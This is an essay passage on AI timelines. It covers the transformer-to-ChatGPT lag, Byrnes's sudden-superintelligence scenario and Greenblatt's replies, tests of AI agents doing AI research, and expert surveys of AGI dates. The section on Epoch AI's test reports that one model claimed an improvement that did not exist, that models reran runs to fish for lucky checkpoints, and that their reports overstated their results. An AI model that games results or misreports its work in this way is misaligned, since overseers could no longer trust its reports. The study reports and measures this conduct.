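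That removes the wait for construction, which was a large part of the delay for LLMs, but the new method may not suit the machines. Transformers spread partly because they process all the words of a training text at once, which keeps thousands of processors busy, while an LSTM has to process the words in order. Chip designers have since adapted their products to transformers. An agent that learns from a single stream of experience could leave most of a data centre idle.

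A laboratory that earns its income from LLMs would have to divert compute from them to an unproven method, so it would want good evidence from smaller runs first. With that evidence, it would probably fund larger runs quickly, as laboratories did with reasoning models.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer gives the best-dated example of the lag between an architecture and its payoff:

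| Date | Event | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, for translation | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | about 10²¹ |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | not published |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

ChatGPT was released five years and five months after "Attention Is All You Need" was published. In the first three of those years, developers multiplied training compute by more than 10,000. Today's data centres could shorten those three years to months.

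The other two and a half years came after GPT-3, when a large enough model already existed. OpenAI spent much of this time learning to make it useful. In January 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. More chips alone wouldn't have produced this training method. So the existing data centres might remove about half of the transformer's lag. A forecaster who assumes they remove nearly all of it needs another reason, such as Byrnes's expectation that a brain-like AI will work out for itself how to be useful.

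The example also favours fast progress because the transformer beat the best translation systems in its first paper, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Within three years, researchers had used it to build GPT-3. JEPA is four years old, and its successes are in simulated mazes and simple tasks with a robot arm. The comparison isn't fair, because JEPA has had far less money, but it has also had much better hardware.

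Other methods have had very different lags. Yann LeCun was training convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but it took 23 years, mostly for lack of data and fast chips, before AlexNet used the same basic design to transform computer vision. For image generators based on diffusion, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, the lag between an influential 2020 paper and the popular products of 2022 was only two years. By then the chips and the collections of captioned pictures already existed. The pattern fits the reply about data centres, but three successful methods are a small and biased sample, because it leaves out the many new architectures that never succeed, which are the majority.

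The choice of endpoint makes an even larger difference. ChatGPT was widely useful but didn't have human-level ability. After more than nine years, the transformer still hasn't met the stricter standard of learning new work as fast as a person. A new architecture designed for that kind of learning might get there sooner. Five years is a reasonable guess for the time from a working idea to a widely useful product, and two or three is plausible with today's hardware, but neither figure includes time for any further ideas that human-level learning may require.

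## Would a new architecture arrive suddenly, and who would find it?

The transformer took more than five years to lead to ChatGPT, and anyone who read the papers could follow its progress. Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to give far less warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once such an AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He expects this stage to last at most two years, which is enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs, assumes millions of person-years for the same stage.

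If Byrnes is right, forecasters can't learn much from the modest results of today's prototypes, because the right method would also produce modest results until shortly before it reached human-level ability.

### Why useful results might come late

Byrnes's argument starts from imitation, which quickly gives an LLM abilities that people find useful. A system that doesn't imitate has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and for most of that process it is worse than existing LLMs. The hard part is finding a method that can make that progress at all. He thinks any obstacle that could stop such a system short of superintelligence would probably have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do original intellectual work.

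Once a new architecture reached human level, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much more useful once someone understood the brain's learning algorithm in outline. Byrnes therefore can't see what would keep the architecture at a middling level for years. He doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week.

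Part of this conclusion comes from his definition of "impressive", which requires intellectual work that LLMs can't already do. That standard has risen a lot since he wrote the essay in June 2025. A new system that proved a modest theorem might have impressed people then, but LLMs now prove famous ones. As LLMs improve, the stage between "impressive" and superintelligence gets shorter, whatever the new method is like.

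A new method could also be useful long before it met that standard. Byrnes himself says an early version might make money in robotics. He also expected new paradigms to struggle to get attention and funding until they could do something LLMs can't. But investors have since put more than a billion dollars each into David Silver's and Yann LeCun's companies, neither of which had a product.

### Weaker versions first

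In the most detailed reply under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that someone will have an incomplete method that wastes compute before anyone has the complete one. He expects a system on a much bigger cluster to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

He also expects developers to combine the incomplete method with what they already have. They could attach it to an LLM, or use 10²⁶ FLOP of compute to train it to imitate the best human data. Either would bring useful results earlier and make the later rise less abrupt.

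Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, so she asks what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. He expects a system that combines imitation with self-learning to be no better than an LLM, and he counts his 30 person-years only from the point where a system is better than an LLM. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from each other's example, and that developers only need some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm has none.

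Greenblatt's argument is stronger so far. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and today's LLMs combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Researchers have already connected a JEPA encoder to an LLM. But these examples show only that such combinations can work, and a future algorithm might not combine as well with other methods.

Another commenter argued from evolution that progress would be gradual. Natural selection works in small steps, and each step usually has to help the animal, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many parts that are useful separately. If there were 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a weak or very expensive AGI, and then need much more work to find the rest. Byrnes replied that the parts essential to AGI may all have to be in place before a system can outdo LLMs. He thinks LLM developers already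 know about the other parts, such as learning from errors in predicted reward.

A third reader offered a better defence of Byrnes's position. People developed the modern steam engine from cruder machines that also worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Likewise, researchers who copy the brain needn't follow the order in which it evolved. So the evolutionary argument shows that a gradual route exists, but researchers might not take it.

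### How AlphaGo Zero passed through the human range

Greenblatt's best evidence comes from Go. He measures a player's skill by how many standard deviations (SD) it is from the average. Among 100,000 to a million players, the best is roughly 4.5 SD above the median.

In one training run, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 2,400 after 15 hours, which would make it roughly the 1,000th-best human player. After 40 hours it had reached about 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 SD for 2.7 times as much compute, so a tenfold increase would bring

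1.9 ÷ log₁₀(40 ÷ 15) ≈ 4.5 SD.

He lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4 SD. Timings from within a single run can make progress look too fast, and the final version, which used a larger network, seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

A skilled amateur might be 2 SD above the median, and a program far better than the champion might be at 7.5 SD. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 4 SD, closing that gap of 5.5 SD takes 10^(5.5/4), or about 24 times as much compute. If each tenfold increase adds only 2 SD, it takes about 560 times as much. Greenblatt rounds this to a range of 30 to 300.

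He expects slower gains once AI systems reach the level of top human professionals. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he published the same month, suggests a gain of about 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with very wide error bars. He based this partly on exam results, where GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5. If the rate of 1.2 SD applied to the whole 5.5 SD, the gain would take about 38,000 times as much effective compute.

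How long a factor of 300 would delay anyone depends on how much compute the first skilled version needs. The table applies all three factors to the estimates from the brain:

| Compute for a skilled-human version (FLOP) | × 30 | × 300 | × 38,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² (Byrnes) | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁴ (lifetime anchor) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 10²⁷ (lifetime anchor × 1,000) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³¹ |

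The largest training runs of 2026 probably use 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Byrnes is right about compute, a large company could make the whole climb at once, even at the slowest rate. If the first version needs 10²⁷ FLOP, developers would have to wait for larger runs. With runs growing fivefold each year, the wait would be one to two years if the climb takes 30 times as much compute as the first version, about three years if it takes 300 times as much and about six if it takes 38,000 times as much, unless better algorithms shortened it. These figures extrapolate far from a result about one board game, but they show that Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about suddenness largely because they disagree about compute.

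The Go results do support Byrnes on one point, because they show that a system that learns without human examples can go from strong to superhuman in about a day. This took no new research in between, although DeepMind had done research beforehand to build the system.

The order of events in Go is evidence against his view. Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human ability. The first AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Imitation had therefore already taken programs past the best humans before AlphaGo Zero appeared. The expensive version also came before the more efficient one. AlphaGo Zero's training probably cost about $10 million, according to AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*. A later open-source program, KataGo, cut the compute needed to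 train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of about 40.

Byrnes has himself compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this comparison, LLMs would first automate a large share of human work. The new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources, which is very different from a small group suddenly succeeding with a few chips.

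Developers might also get more warning than Byrnes expects. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained AlphaZero to play Hex, a game whose difficulty depends on the size of the board. Results on small boards predicted how much compute the system would need on much larger ones. If a general learner behaved the same way, its developers could predict superhuman performance while the system was still weak. But they would need a series of easier and harder versions of the same task, and nobody has one for a task like running a company. Games also suit this kind of learning unusually well, so we can't tell from Go whether a general learner would improve as fast.

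### Would someone have found it already?

Another objection is that AI is so profitable that someone would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes associates this view with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that AI progress will be gradual. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, but none of these had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it, as better AI methods do. His example of the nuclear chain reaction is a closer comparison, because it had to wait until physicists understood the nucleus, and a much better AI method may also depend on something researchers don't yet understand.

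He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. He imagined a critic answering that companies would have solved it if they had spent as much on it as on AI, and replied that they might have, "But not necessarily." It has since been proved with the help of Claude, a product of that spending on AI.

The example still supports Byrnes's narrow point that the lack of a better learning method today doesn't show that none exists. A proof was possible all along, but nobody found one for 167 years. However, the example is no longer a good reason to expect a long wait, because the critic turned out to be largely right about what the money would do. It also gives little support to Byrnes's idea that the missing insight may be simple. He had suggested that the proof might look elegant in hindsight, but the formal version is 17 million lines long. That length exaggerates how complicated the ideas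 are, though, because a formal proof spells out so much.

The proof also weakens Byrnes's prediction about who will make the discovery. He expects LLMs to help with the search only in the way programming libraries and Google do, but no earlier tool of that kind did anything comparable in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* credits scale for recent models' ability to handle such problems, which would make the proof a success for the existing paradigm. However, a computer can't check a learning algorithm step by step as it can a proof. The only way to test one is to train a system with it and see what it can do.

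Years of attempts to replace the transformer are more direct evidence. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* lists three designs that have matched it but not greatly surpassed it, RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, and concludes that most gains come from scale. But researchers usually train all of these designs the same way, by adjusting weights in small steps to predict text. Their similar results suggest that rearranging that kind of network would bring little further improvement. Much less effort has gone into systems that learn from a lifetime of experience, so the failure to find a good one is weaker evidence against them.

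### What laboratories would do if LLMs stalled

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and asks how different the next method would have to be. He arranges AI's main advances in a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning and the transformer to the reasoning models of 2024, and looks for the latest ancestor that LLMs and AGI could share. Since the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable imitation of how it learns, he expects AGI to branch off no earlier than deep learning. He therefore uses the ages of deep learning and the transformer to estimate the wait.

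The next idea may be harder to find than the last, because researchers have already found the easy ones. Alexander replies that growing fields usually offset this by adding researchers, so the time between advances stays about the same. AI research has grown exceptionally fast, and he expects AI systems to add to the workforce. He therefore treats his estimates as upper bounds, though the rule behind them gives a wide range of possible waits with no upper limit.

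He also argues that the leading laboratories have little reason to risk computing power on something else while larger LLMs keep getting better. If that progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume where it had left off. He concludes that the LLM trend may be the best forecast even for someone who thinks LLMs will fail.

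For this to take only a few months, one of those proposals has to work. Sutton's OaK still lacks a method for inventing useful features, and LeCun's JEPA has no mechanism for setting itself up for a new task. A laboratory can use more compute to scale up a design that already works on a small scale, but not to supply these missing parts. Alexander's argument is more convincing for reasoning models, which laboratories scaled quickly once they had evidence that the training worked.

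He also has no strong reason to expect progress to resume at the old rate. Byrnes expects a jump, but if the first version is weak, progress could just as easily go backwards. One of Byrnes's readers, who gives some probability to a training run as small as a human lifetime being enough, put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if LLM progress fizzled. This reader is far less optimistic than Alexander, although both expect existing computers to help.

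Progress has not stalled so far, so this remains untested. Rodriguez reports that METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up since October 2025 and that additional compute doesn't explain the speedup. Success with LLMs could delay the search for a new paradigm by keeping the largest laboratories busy, or shorten it if LLMs can take over the searching.

### Can AI systems invent a training method?

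Epoch AI tested this directly by asking two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

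GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The method slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for that. The method also seems to have been drawn from existing ones. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' reports overstated how new and effective their methods were, so a person would have to check everything.

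While Epoch AI was finishing the work, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO, though its output didn't mention this. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, so these models had trouble making a good idea work even when their training had already covered it.

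Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling an LLM's personality traits and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data meets unfamiliar data. Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded Claude's work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of Claude's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

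The agents handled the engineering better than the researchers' colleagues had predicted. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable, since the human authors had started with similar ones.

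The agents then dropped those ideas too soon. In the personality study, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, decided that no such signal would. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for running costs. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

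Giving up early is especially harmful in a search for a new paradigm, because a different way of learning may perform worse than LLMs for years, just as convolutional networks lagged behind other methods until large data sets and fast chips arrived. An agent that abandons SDPO after a few bad runs would probably abandon such a method too.

The two tests are small, and neither shows how often human researchers would succeed under the same conditions. SDPO was chosen because it succeeded, and most human projects don't produce anything as good. The graders in the second test had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. Still, they complained about basic faults, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow.

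### Where a score is available

Agents do much better when they can measure whether each change has helped. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent two days trying about 700 changes to the code that trains a small language model. The agent kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. In a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, and they credited AI systems in four recent improvements.

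Some ideas from such contests work at scale. Muon, a method for updating weights that came out of the same contest, now helps train very large models. But Prime Intellect, which ran 18 models on a similar task 153 times for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, does not express strong confidence that methods found this way would carry over to real training.

A new paradigm would need changes to how a system learns, but agents often adjust settings instead. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) examined 263 submissions in which agents changed training code. In 141 of them, the agents altered only things like the training budget or run settings, and their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed the learning itself, such as the training goal or the rule for updating weights, and averaged 0.226. The difference may partly reflect better agents attempting deeper changes. Still, the results show that agents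 can make useful changes to a learning method, at least when they start with a working one and receive a score.

The companies' reports on their own research are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning, and that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic claims a larger role for Claude, with people making fewer than a tenth of its decisions about research direction, according to The Decoder's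 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But Anthropic describes that role as incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which leaves the shifts to people.

### How much AI could shorten the wait

Suppose people working alone would need ten years to find a new learning method and get it working. They would spend five years deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and five writing code and running experiments. If agents made the second part ten times faster, the total would be

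5 + 5 ÷ 10 = 5.5 years.

Even if that part took no time, five years of work requiring judgement would remain. To shorten the wait further, agents would have to help with this work, which Kirgis and colleagues found they did worst. The split between the two parts is invented, but the tests suggest that agents can already shorten the wait considerably but can't make the discovery themselves.

The estimate could soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. People who follow AI closely have also underestimated how much it would speed up research. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2 times. If agents learned to judge which failing ideas deserve more time, the remaining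 five years could shrink. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis's team, warns that other limits might then become important, such as compute or the need to collect real-world data.

Agents that are good at engineering but poor at judgement also affect who is likely to make the discovery. A small group such as Oak Lab has ideas but few engineers, so it may gain more from such agents than a company that already employs hundreds of engineers. If a convincing test can run on a few chips, these agents make Byrnes's scenario of a discovery by a small group more plausible than it was when he wrote the essay. If the test needs 10²⁴ FLOP or more, the group would have to persuade a large company to run it.

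## Surveys, forecasts and their record

Many published dates for human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has the longest-running series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

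In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. The newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, moved that date to 2042. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about one person in ten replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few employees of the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, because such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

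The expected date of human-level AI has moved both later and earlier across surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents gave even odds by about 2040 to 2050, though for the easier standard of doing most professions as well as a typical person. In 2019, new participants in the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave 2060. Researchers who had answered in 2016 were also surveyed again in 2019, and as a group they moved their date from 2062 to 2076. The largest move to an earlier date came between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after the release of ChatGPT.

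### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts gave some participants a different question. They had to say when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. The table shows the years by which respondents gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
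| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. AI Impacts can't fully explain why they aren't. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate things a computer might do, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a judge. If new wording moves the median by half a century, few respondents can have had a settled date in mind.

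The analysts' choices affect the result too. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to those points and then combine everyone's curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, if three people gave 2035, 2045 and 2150 as their even-odds dates, the median would be 2045 but the mean would be 2077.

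### Panels and forecasting sites in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey from April and May. That survey defined AGI as a commercial system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

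The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. An 80% chance that AGI comes at all and a 50% chance that it then comes by 2050 make only a 40% chance by 2050. Overall even odds require a conditional chance of

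0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%,

which falls around 2057 on a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065.

The panel has had trouble with its wording before. One question asked what share of panellists would later describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome and then corrected this, according to a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ a lot, since someone who is 90% sure of slow progress might still expect 30% of the panel to call it moderate.

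In the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compares LEAP with two other 2026 forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can say what would prove it wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives 2028 for an AI that could take over the coding at an AI company. His date is compatible with LEAP's.

The Metaculus forecasting community's date for a demanding version of AGI was about November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), which gives the figure second-hand. That is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, even though Metaculus requires some robotic skill, such as assembling a model car, and LEAP requires none. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from who is answering. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking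 AGI timelines* raises the same concern about Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team whose members were already interested in AI. It adds that skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to something new and distant.

None of these surveys asks when a machine will learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a person. A system could meet LEAP's definition of AGI after training on vast records of every occupation and still be slow to learn new work.

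### Do researchers expect a new method?

Surveys on whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI are more relevant to self-learning architectures. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Reasoning models were only months old then, and it isn't clear whether training them counts as scaling up a current approach or as a new one.

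The news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, but the poll shows that researchers can think AGI needs a breakthrough without expecting a long wait.

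### Dates from people with a rival method

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), estimated in November 2025 that it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he expected LLM developers' current approach to make some further progress and "then peter out".

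Sutskever's main reason is that LLMs generalise much worse than people do. Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but it can't have prepared them to program. Yet people learn programming quickly and reliably, so he concludes that they have a better general method of learning, which machines could copy. He imagines the result as a bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

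He says he has many opinions about the underlying principle but can't discuss them freely, so nobody outside SSI can tell whether his range comes from experiments or intuition. He names one possible obstacle, which is that neurons might do more computation than researchers think. He doubts that testing the idea will take the largest computers, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which together match about two of today's.

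Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, expects a breakthrough soon from outside LLMs. His Hyperon project combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), he gives 2027–28 as his best guess.

| Forecaster | Event | When said | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | AI "not unlike human beings" | 2022 | 25% chance by 2030 | Computing keeps getting cheaper |
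| Carmack | "Initial success" in AGI | 2023 | 60% chance by 2030 | Only a handful of simple ideas are missing |
| Byrnes | Brain-like AGI | June 2025 | 2030–2050 | The brain shows that a compact learning algorithm exists |
| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | November 2025 | 2030–2045 | People learn new subjects by a principle machines could use |
| LeCun | AI close to human level, or at least a dog's | December 2025 | 2030–2035, or 2045 and later if a new obstacle appears | World models need a few more breakthroughs |
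| Goertzel | Human-level AGI | January 2026 | 2027–2028 | Several alternatives to LLMs are in progress |

David Silver's company has given no date. Byrnes, Sutskever and LeCun all start their ranges five years after they spoke. Five years looks more like a round number chosen out of habit than the result of a calculation, and none of them says how likely the early end is.

Most of these forecasters have money or careers at stake. Sutskever was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when he turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI. An investor in SSI has to believe that the present leaders will stall and that something better will arrive soon enough to be worth the wait, and Sutskever's forecast is compatible with both beliefs. Goertzel leads an alliance with its own cryptocurrency token, which he and Shapira discuss in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The heads of LLM companies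 benefit if LLMs win instead, but forecasting an early date helps them raise money too.

Money can't be the whole explanation, because Byrnes has no such company and hopes that nobody builds a brain-like AI soon, yet he gives nearly the same range as Sutskever. A selection effect is harder to rule out. People tend to spend their careers on a method because they expect it to work, and those who expected it to take a century mostly chose something else. In a poll at a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of respondents expected it within ten years. Goertzel's company helped run that poll, according to Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*.

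Employees of LLM companies are a similarly selected group. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May that there was a 60% chance an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Insiders may also be better informed, so it helps to check how such forecasts have turned out.

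### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2018 Goertzel said that people were "less than ten years from creating human-level AI", and jokingly named 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday. In 2024 he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely, with a chance of 2027, according to Al-Sibai in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. He has since moved his estimate a year or two earlier. His dates have therefore stayed within a few years of each other, and his 2018 deadline doesn't expire until 2028. But he also said in 2018 that the core algorithms already existed and only needed connecting in new ways. An LLM that reached human level in 2028 would fit his date but show that his reason for it was wrong.

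Several leading researchers made early predictions about AI that proved wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon predicting in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky predicting in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In 1988 Hans Moravec was confident that humanlike computers would exist by around 2010. Because the archive collects only failed predictions, it can't show how often forecasters are wrong.

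In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked no different from other people's. AI Impacts later traced this last finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error. When AI Impacts analysed the same predictions, it found that researchers who worked on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, as would be expected if people who think it is near are more likely to choose that work. After AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the philosopher Émile Torres still cited a 2012 finding, apparently the mistaken one, as a reason to distrust such polls, Breezy Scroll reports.

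Over the past two years, forecasters have mostly made the opposite error and expected progress to be slower than it was. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. In 2025 Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about LLMs, also underestimated progress when he called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

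Todd was also far off, having given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts also underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring of 2026 they expected the longest task that an AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies have been too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that things they expected within six months have usually taken 6 to 18 months.

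AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known figures much more harshly, counting one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its sample favours bold ones. Benaich has scored his own report's ten predictions for the past year as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

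Forecasts of AGI have usually predicted it too early, while recent forecasts of what LLMs would do have predicted it too late. Someone predicting an LLM's test scores in 2025 could measure a method that already worked and that companies were spending billions to scale, whereas Minsky had no such method in 1970. Forecasters of a self-learning architecture are closer to Minsky's position, though they know much more about the brain and have far larger computers. LLMs' faster-than-expected progress over the past two years is good evidence that a working method can improve very fast, but it doesn't show how soon people will find another one.

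### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. He said in a July interview with Wiblin (2026) that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

If progress mostly requires small improvements to existing systems, he thinks today's models may be able to make them. But he doesn't think they have shown they can produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach behind neural networks.

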